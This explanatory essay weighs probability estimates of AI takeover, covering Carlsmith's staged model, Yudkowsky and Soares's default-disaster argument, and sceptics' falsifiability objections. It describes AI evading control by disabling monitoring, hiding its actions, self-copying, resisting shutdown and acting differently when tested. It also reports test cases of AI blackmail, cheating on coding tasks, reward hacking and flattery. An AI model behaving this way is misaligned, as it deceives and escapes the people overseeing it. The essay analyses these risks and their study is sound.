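# How likely is AI takeover? Assigning probabilities to claims that cannot yet be tested, and what they mean for research funding

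## What is claimed and why it is hard to test

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Researchers from 13 countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 judged that present systems lack the abilities this would take (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). The dispute is about later systems, and it is unusually wide. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%.

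Such figures are known as P(doom), and part of the gap between them may arise because people use the term differently. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a P(doom) mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

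### The outcomes in question

Loss of control is the broadest of them. It means that AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. That wording follows the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* loosens the definition slightly, to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser still, because it does not require the loss to be permanent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's wording: humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

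Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control, found no agreed one, and proposed a scale with three levels. The lowest, "deviation", does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Two people who both call loss of control likely may agree about very little, because one means the bounded kind and the other means the strict kind.

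Loss of control can also be passive or active. In the passive form, people hand decisions over to AI systems. A bank lets one approve loans, a ministry lets one draft its rules, and after enough of these steps nobody has the knowledge or authority to take the decisions back, even if no system resists. In the active form, AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them by disabling monitoring, hiding what they are doing or copying themselves to other machines. *The Singapore Consensus* covers both forms. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on the active one, which it says would require three things at once: systems able to undermine control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

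AI takeover is the extreme form of active loss of control. Redwood Research is a group that works on keeping AI systems under control. Its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AIs "seizing effectively all power". Misaligned here means that the systems flagrantly act against their developer's intentions and no other human group controls them. The definition excludes power that humans sell to AI systems in deals the systems largely honour.

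An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as catastrophic rather than existential because Europe recovered. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never again have a say in their future, is also existential. The passive form of loss of control could lead to it without a takeover.

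Survey designers often prefer to ask about outcomes they can count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That definition might include a war that AI made deadlier, even if no takeover occurred, and it would exclude a takeover that killed few people.

One person can therefore hold quite different probabilities for these outcomes without contradiction. In the Redwood Research notes, for example, the author puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25% if a takeover happens. Roughly 15 points of that come from AI-run industry making the planet unliveable, 4 from systems with an active motive to kill people, and 5 from the violence of the takeover itself. In the remaining three-quarters of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are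 about half of humanity. Much of this depends on his guess that AI systems which had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, which he thinks is perhaps 85% likely. A reader who replied under the post found the argument's structure reasonable but could not go above 10% to 15%.

Suppose someone thinks takeover is 20% likely and accepts the 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction. Her probability of extinction through takeover is then 5%. If she also regards any takeover as a permanent loss and adds 10% for gradual disempowerment without a takeover, her probability of an existential catastrophe is 30%. She could sincerely give 5%, 20% or 30% as her P(doom).

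### Credence and Bayes' rule

All of these numbers are credences. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 80% confident in a claim and so has a credence of 0.8. Philosophers have long tried to link credences to behaviour, and Frank Ramsey linked them to betting. On his account, a person with a credence of 0.3 in a proposition will pay up to $3 for a ticket that returns $10 if the proposition is true. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* works through this example. The betting test works poorly when the proposition is human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

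The laws of probability require that a person's credences fit together. Credences in a set of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to 1, for instance. The laws do not tell anyone where to start, and a credence of 20% in an AI catastrophe is as coherent as one of 0.12%. What they do settle, together with Bayes' rule, is how far a given piece of evidence should move a person from wherever she started. The rule is simplest in odds, where a credence of 20% becomes 1 to 4:

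odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a woman wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains on one night in five, so her odds of rain are 1 to 4. She looks out and the street is wet. The street is wet nine times in ten after rain. It is wet one time in ten after a dry night, because a cleaning lorry sometimes comes past. The likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds become 9 to 4 and her credence in rain goes from 20% to 69%. If the lorry came every night, the street would be wet whether or not it had rained. The ratio would be 1, and her credence would stay at 20%.

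Much of the argument over AI takeover is about how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Present chatbots, for example, are mostly friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, reply that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about a system's goals. In other words, they think the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that a chatbot would be about as likely to sound friendly whether or not its goals were dangerous. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, answer in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the same reasoning could explain away anybody's kindness, since a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. That is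 true, but the poisoning theory is absurd mainly because so few colleagues are poisoners, which is a fact about the starting odds. For AI systems more capable than any yet built, the starting odds are in dispute.

### Three complaints in one word

The term "unfalsifiable" in the Mechanize title comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science who wanted a criterion for separating science from non-science. According to the encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability*, a hypothesis is falsifiable if one can deduce from it a prediction that somebody could check. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis is false, since a true statement cannot imply a false one, but a successful prediction does not prove it true. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation implied a particular slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, and astronomers measured a different one, which was evidence against the theory.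 Popper's favourite contrast was with psychoanalysis, which he thought could explain whatever a patient did. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, because his criterion is only a test of whether a claim is scientific.

Probabilities do not fit this scheme well. "There is a 20% chance of takeover" is consistent with either outcome, so neither can refute it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), raises the same objection to a figure of 30%. But a single dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast of rain either, and people rightly trust weather forecasts, so something else must distinguish those forecasts from estimates of takeover risk.

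Critics who call the takeover claim unfalsifiable may mean any of three things. The most literal is that no possible observation could count against it, which is true of few of the claims people make. "AI takeover will happen by 2100" is false if humans are still in charge on 1 January 2101. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and everyone survived. Only the undated claim, that takeover will happen eventually, is compatible with any number of years without a takeover.

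A more serious complaint is that nothing anyone can observe before the event would test the claim, which makes it untestable in practice even if it is falsifiable in principle. Barnett and colleagues do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to predict something about weaker systems, and they call a theory with no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". How far the complaint holds is partly an empirical question. *The Singapore Consensus* concedes that assessing loss of control is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", yet it also lists experiments on component abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. It is uncertain whether results on components carry over to the whole, and the 2026 Safety Report finds the evidence insufficient to determine how today's abilities and propensities would scale. Sceptics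 face the same problem, since the claim that there will be no takeover by 2100 cannot be confirmed until then.

The remaining complaint is that people who hold the claim reinterpret every result as support. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then declared each surprise compatible with what they had always thought. Treating every result as support would violate Bayes' rule, under which a result can raise a credence only if the opposite result would have lowered it. If seeing a wet street raises the woman's credence in rain from 20% to 69%, seeing a dry one has to lower it, to about 3%. So anyone who takes an AI system's misconduct as a sign of coming takeover must take good conduct as a sign against it, though perhaps a weak one.

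The same rules of evidence apply to critics. Barnett and colleagues count chatbots' everyday friendliness as evidence against the theory that AI systems have alien drives. They also count documented misconduct, including blackmail in tests, as evidence against it, because they consider such behaviour recognisably human. This position is consistent, but it leaves only recognisably alien behaviour as evidence for the theory, and it would help if they specified in advance what that behaviour would look like.

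### No track record, and perhaps no one to keep it

We can trust a forecaster's 70% chance of rain if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives that number, even though no single day proves her reliable. Elections are rarer and each is different, but forecasters can use polls and earlier elections, and they learn the result soon after the vote. Superforecasters are generalists with proven records on short-range questions of this kind. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that their record applies to their general practice on such questions and is not evidence about the accuracy of a probability they give to an unprecedented event.

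One usual remedy is a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. An insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the accident rate among drivers of that age. For AI takeover, the probability depends largely on which class is chosen. The Cosmos Institute essay lists new technologies going wrong, species-level catastrophes and unprecedented transitions in the nature of intelligence, each of which suggests a different probability. It follows the philosopher Alan Hájek in holding that people who treat probability as personal confidence cannot avoid the choice either. Freitas Groff (2023) still made estimates this way, calling the exercise rough and full of subjective judgement. The degree of control he expected AI to gain over the world was far higher than his probability of human extinction, and his estimate of existential risk, which includes permanent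 disempowerment, fell between the two.

Reaching 2101 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. The worried forecasters' 20% gives that outcome a probability of 0.80 and the sceptics' 0.12% gives it 0.9988, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.25 in the sceptics' favour. Someone who began evenly split between the two figures would favour the sceptics' by only 56% to 44% after three-quarters of a century. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the worried figure by 167 to 1, but if it took the form of extinction, no one would be left to use that evidence. Questions about the death of 10% of humanity avoid this last problem, since most people could still be alive to learn the outcome.

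People have drawn five main conclusions from this situation, three about the takeover claim itself and two about funding. Some think takeover is a serious or likely prospect because of how developers train AI systems and what very capable systems would do with goals of their own. Their critics think a claim that can hardly be checked against observation deserves little weight, whatever probability people assign to it. Others think the evidence is too thin to justify any single probability, high or low. Some would fund research on loss of control first, arguing that even a modest probability of so large a loss justifies doing so. Others would divide the money among many AI risks, including harms that are already happening.

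## The view that takeover is a serious or likely prospect

People who expect an AI takeover, or think one likely enough to worry about, mostly argue for it in one of two ways. Some divide the path to catastrophe into stages, estimate how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Others argue that catastrophe is the default result of building AI systems much more capable than people, and that survival is what needs explaining. The best-known calculation by stages came to about 5%, while the main proponents of the default argument consider catastrophe nearly certain.

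### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did the calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He starts from the idea that a system which makes plans has a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A system trying to raise a company's profits, for example, will do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Carlsmith says a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

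His six premises all concern the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that plan and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
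| 3. It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

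His doubts come mostly from expecting people to notice the problem and react. On premise 3, he expects the goals of machine-learning systems to be hard to control, but he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many failures before deployment and developers to watch for deceptive systems. On premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. He puts premise 5 at 40% because a trillion dollars in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far from the end of human control. He notes that people have held back from technologies before, such as human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. But he thinks competition works against all this, because some developers will be less careful than others and the careful ones will feel pressure to keep up.

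Carlsmith told readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he multiplied his lowest and then his highest estimates for the premises, he got about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, for the same event and deadline. A year later, in an essay on how people change their minds about AI risk, he explained what had been wrong with the 5%. He had given the relevant systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so a total of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did exist. That meant predicting that if he saw machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that things would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that.

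Faster progress in AI cannot explain this increase by itself, because even if premises 1 and 2 became certain and the other four stayed the same, the product of the six probabilities would be 9.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have judged failures of alignment or containment to be more likely than before, or given more weight to paths that the six premises leave out.

Carlsmith's reason for revising the figure is slightly odd, because he was forecasting his own fear, not citing a new fact about AI. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely to her once she is on the plane shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith discusses this case and replies that his future self will know far more about AI than he does, and that he would defer to that self just as readily if it were less afraid. Readers who don't share his fear can still use the consistency check. Anyone who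 gives an overall probability of disaster has also implied a probability of disaster once the systems exist, and may find that they don't believe the implied figure.

By November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith put the probability that AI would destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits, without limiting the estimate to a particular period. He had spent much of that year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) safe, and the work had made him more pessimistic. He describes the plan as either getting lucky, because no great scientific advance turns out to be needed, or having weaker AI systems make that advance quickly. Those systems might be unreliable or working against the researchers, who would find their output increasingly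 hard to check.

### Disaster as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI systems. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside a modern system until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the following conclusions.

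Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks will tend to make it pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps it succeed. Those goals will probably not be the ones its developers intended. The book compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet food and sex helped them do so. Once their descendants had enough technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Likewise, an AI system's goals might match its developers' wishes during training but differ from them when it has options it never had before.

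Nearly any goal of this kind would be easier to achieve with more of the Earth's resources, and without people who could switch the system off or build a rival to it. The system would not need to hate people to harm them. The book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes the most likely result as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end, killing humanity in the process. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people would lose any fight with a superintelligence. They compare it to an amateur playing the best chess program, who can predict that she will lose even though she can't predict the program's moves. Finally, engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would leave no one alive to learn from it. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help, because those systems could not defeat people even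 if they tried.

The two authors admit that they can't describe how the end would come. They are still very confident that it would, because they think that very few of the goals a system might end up with would leave people alive and well, and that developers have no method for giving it one of those goals on the first attempt. They don't claim to be completely certain. The website compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though the friend might reach a hospital and be saved by a miracle cure.

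Their claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want governments to prevent that. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, reports the view of MIRI's researchers that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will bring an unprecedented catastrophe. They would not rule out such AI within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Because these claims assume that the AI is built, the fair comparison is with Carlsmith's original 8%, which assumes that the dangerous systems exist, rather than with his 5%. The comparison is still rough, since his premise 1 requires less than superintelligence.

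### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (October 2026) puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%. Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, does not claim that either side has won the argument. He adds that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths could come after that period.

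Irving says he isn't claiming precision with his 50% estimate. It expresses his view that several of the most basic debates about AI and its safety are unresolved and will stay that way until it is too late to change course. He is more definite about what an AI system would need to kill everyone. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he lists four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He thinks these are very close to what companies already deliberately train for. What goals AI systems will have and how people will respond are separate questions. He would pause AI development now.

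An unresolved debate doesn't by itself imply a 50% probability of catastrophe. Suppose three open questions each have an even chance of a bad answer, and the answers are independent. The probability of catastrophe is 12.5% if it requires three bad answers, and 87.5% if one is enough. Irving's uncertainty could support either number, or 50%, depending on how the questions are connected. It better supports his practical conclusion, because people who can't expect an answer in time have to decide without one.

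### What researchers said in September 2026

A month before Irving's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted at length in FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the same week, gave two warnings, one reported in Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) and the other in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. At the end of the month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, spoke in a video for the non-profit Palisade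 Research, described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These statements differ in what they predict and by when, although they reached the public as a single alarm.

| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given; he says AI's builders believe it "could" happen |
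| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade, so by about September 2036 | More than 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | No date; applies if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment | He expects the loss of control |
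| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None given | At least 10% |

The press can easily drop the time period when it repeats such figures. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) appears to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over his decade, a little over 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. His estimate for that period is probably even lower, because he called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, and said that his worry was about future systems that improve themselves.

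The numbers are mostly minimums. Hubinger said more than 10%, Nanda at least 10%, and Carlsmith "double-digit". All of these are compatible with 30%, so averaging them as if they were estimates gives too low a figure. Nobody calculated them from past cases. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear something more like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

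The outsiders have understood correctly. A credence of 10% can rest on very thin evidence and still mean that the speaker thinks disaster has about a one-in-ten chance of happening. Thin evidence means that the figure might easily change. Carlsmith gave numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" would have told his readers less. A figure like his is precise enough to distinguish his view from that of someone at 0.1%, but not from that of someone at 7%. All these people also chose to speak, so their statements don't show what a typical researcher thinks, which surveys try to measure.

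### Do stage models understate the risk?

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's commit what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is dividing an event into many steps, giving each a middling probability, and taking the small product seriously. A well-known example is Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of doing so. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump roughly even odds at each.

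Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. Someone estimating them could still treat the stages as if they were independent, because it is hard to imagine properly a world in which those premises are all true. By the time premise 4 has come true, dangerous systems have passed the tests, been deployed by companies, and caused a trillion dollars of damage. People who failed to prevent this may also be bad at stopping what comes next. If thinking harder about that world led someone to raise premise 4 from 65% to 80% and premise 5 from 40% to 60%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 9.5%.

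People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and with enough premises this reluctance keeps the final probability low. A forecaster who never goes above 90% on any of six premises can't get above 53% for the conclusion, whatever the evidence is. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For instance, somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls his figure a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for the paths his premises leave out.

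Carlsmith tested whether the number of premises affected his estimate by rewriting the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because by then he was used to his own numbers. His main reply, in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that leaving a claim in one piece can also mislead, by hiding how many things it needs to be true, and he doesn't see giving up the method as a solution. Some events do require many steps, and a low probability is then correct.

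Soares raises a deeper objection, that it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any of several failures would be enough, than as a series of steps that must all occur. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports this objection and adds that Carlsmith, who asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, could instead ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state requires four things: researchers learn to align superintelligence, the leading companies all use the method, governments stop everybody else, and the arrangement lasts. At 70% each, the chance of success is 24%. Multiplying probabilities in this way can therefore make either disaster or safety look unlikely, depending on which one the forecaster breaks into steps.

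Which list is right depends on whether people can recover from mistakes. If failures usually lead to recalls, new laws and better methods, many things have to go wrong before a takeover can happen. If one undetected failure in a very capable system is final, staying safe means avoiding every such failure. Carlsmith gives weight to recovery, as his doubts about premises 4 and 5 show. He thinks slow progress in AI would favour recovery and very rapid progress would not.

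Not every critic of stage models thinks they understate the risk. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that an average is misleading when the probability of each step is uncertain across several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Dividing the problem into stages therefore doesn't determine whether the estimate will be high or low. It does help readers see which premise they disagree with, which a single figure such as 5% or 50% would not.

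### Does the default argument hide a chain?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also has steps, though they don't multiply probabilities for them. If somebody builds a superintelligence, disaster requires five things: the system pursues goals persistently, those goals are wrong, achieving them calls for removing people, the system is able to do so, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 90% probability given the earlier ones, the probability of disaster is 59%. For that to reach 95%, each step would need a probability of about 99%.

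Most steps in the argument are open to doubt. The pressure towards goal-seeking might be real but weak, and produce systems that pursue goals only weakly. A takeover would have to overcome physical obstacles, such as laboratories, factories and power stations that people run and can shut down, and defenders, like attackers, would have many options. Carlsmith also doubts the popular comparison of humans facing superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

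Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the five steps are not independent. A grandmaster playing a beginner has to get through the opening, the middle game and the endgame, but it would be a mistake to give her a 90% chance in each and conclude that she has a 73% chance of winning, because the same skill helps her in all three. Similarly, a large enough advantage in ability would make it likely both that an AI system could take over and that people would fail to stop it.

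That reply is convincing for the steps that depend on a system's ability, but ability does not determine goals. The grandmaster will beat the beginner if she tries to, but her rating doesn't show whether she will try. Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim that the goals will be wrong on the comparison with evolution and on the present lack of any way to read or set a system's goals. These are good reasons for worry, but they seem weaker as reasons for 99%, because developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for a particular result and can test and retrain a system many times. Critics add that nobody can test the claim about goals in advance.

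Carlsmith's 2023 essay points out that near certainty also limits how much a person can expect to change her mind. Her credence should equal the credence she expects, on average, to have after seeing more evidence, so if she is almost sure, she should think it very unlikely that she will ever become much less sure. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts his P(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios, so he should see at most a 1% chance that it will ever fall to 99%. Someone at 98% should see at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 80%, whatever researchers discover about how AI systems come to have goals.

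## The view that the claims are untestable and deserve little weight

Sceptics can consider an AI takeover very unlikely without showing that it is impossible. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, so a new one starts with a low probability. Good evidence could raise that probability, but sceptics think that the argument for takeover makes few predictions anyone can check, and that today's AI systems, which mostly do what people ask, look like ordinary technology with ordinary faults. Someone who accepts all this can find the argument interesting and still put the probability far below 1%.

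Some estimates are much lower. In the comments under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader gave a probability below 0.001%, or one in 100,000, that a single person or AI agent will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years. The reader's main reason was how widely power is spread today. Even Elon Musk's $765 billion fortune equals only about 0.5% of the value of the world's listed companies. The reader called the figure a guess but offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. The estimate covers only a decade and leaves out a takeover by many AI systems acting together. It is also extremely confident, since someone who made a thousand guesses that deserved that much confidence would have a 99% chance of getting every one right.

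### The evidence that critics find missing

Barnett and colleagues focus their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they think it comes closest to a standard statement of the case for doom. They complain that its main chapter on why AI systems would have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of conversation between two fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real systems. The book's online appendix does list cases in which real AI models have blackmailed people in tests, chosen to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario, cheated on programming tasks, made antisemitic remarks, flattered users excessively and drawn some users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things too, and that most chatbots, like most humans, rarely do the worst of them.

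The three founders think everyday observations should have counted against the theory. Millions of people talk to AI systems each day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and developers keep giving the systems new tools. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch these systems plotting to kill everybody, but hardly anyone does. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing each version, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without any great discovery about alignment.

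S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no existing system could take over or survive without people, so a system that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. If so, the theory never predicted plots at this stage, and their absence is weak evidence against it. But this reply works best for a system clever enough to know that it should wait. If training tends to produce dangerous goals, weaker systems should have them too, and researchers should be able to find traces of those goals in systems that aren't yet good at hiding them.

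As an example of behaviour that doesn't look human, S.K. also cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. That is odd, but human mystics have been fond of spirals too, and a fixation is very different from a goal that a system would fight people to achieve. S.K. makes a better point in the same reply, that human-like drives would be little comfort because people with human drives have committed genocide. Evidence that AI systems resemble people would therefore not show that they are safe to put in charge.

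Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI system, which they think makes it more like a human upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it. One reader of the repost objected that developers choose only a fairly simple scoring rule and an automatic process makes the adjustments, so reaching every connection doesn't give developers fine control over the system's goals. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that training might fail, not how often it does.

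The remaining dispute is about whether people get more than one try, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stretch between AI systems too weak to resist control and systems able to kill everyone. In that period, systems could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people could notice and correct problems. Barnett and colleagues compare systems at this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. This account of how abilities will grow is plausible. But it doesn't settle whether the faults people correct along the way are the ones that matter at the end, because a system that would turn on people only when it could win gives them nothing to correct until then.

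Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They give no probability of takeover. They argue against the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, and a reader could accept most of the essay while still holding Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%.

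The three founders have a stake in the answer. Their essay opens with critics' claim that their work will destroy the world, and if those critics are right, the company should stop. The other side has interests too. Safety researchers' jobs and grants depend on others taking the danger seriously, Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and talk of world-changing AI can help a company raise money. These interests are a good reason not to accept anyone's probability on trust, but they matter less where the argument is public and readers can check it.

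### Which claims the charge fits

"Unfalsifiable" can mean that no evidence could count against a claim, that nobody can test it before the event, or that its holders explain away whatever happens. Critics often attack several claims at once, but these three complaints do not apply equally well to every claim.

| Claim | Could anything count against it? | Can anyone test it before the event? | Do its holders explain away contrary results? |
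|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover will happen eventually | No | No | They have no need to |
| Superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone | Yes, if somebody builds it and people survive | Only indirectly | Critics say so, with some justice |
| Training gives AI systems goals that their developers did not intend | Yes | Yes, on present systems | Sometimes |
| An existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 has a 5% chance (Carlsmith, 2021) | No single outcome could refute it | Partly, one premise at a time | Little sign of it |
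| Humans will still be in control in 2100 | Yes, a takeover | Only indirectly | Sometimes |

The complaint about explaining away matters most for the claim about training, because that claim supports the larger one and people can test it now. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misconduct as strong evidence and friendliness as weak evidence, which can be reasonable. Suppose a certain test has a 30% chance of catching an AI system in serious misconduct if their theory is true, and a 10% chance if the rival theory is true. Someone who starts with a credence of 20% in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should raise it to 43% if the test catches misconduct, but lower it only to 16% if it doesn't.

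Ten clean tests in a row, however, would lower her estimate to about 2% if the tests were independent. They would not be independent if the systems behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested, which S.K. thinks the leading systems probably do. This reply is fair only if researchers can check for such recognition separately. If they can't, no number of clean results could count against the theory, and the critics' complaint is justified.

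Sceptics make the same mistake if they count both friendliness and human-like misconduct as support for their own view.

### When both sides expect the same observations

Defenders of the takeover argument reply that a theory is testable only against a rival that predicts something different. Their predictions differ clearly from those of people who thought AI would never become very capable, but much less from those of Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AI systems powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances. If both sides give the same probability to everything seen so far, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence favours neither side and the sceptics' theory is as untested as the takeover argument.

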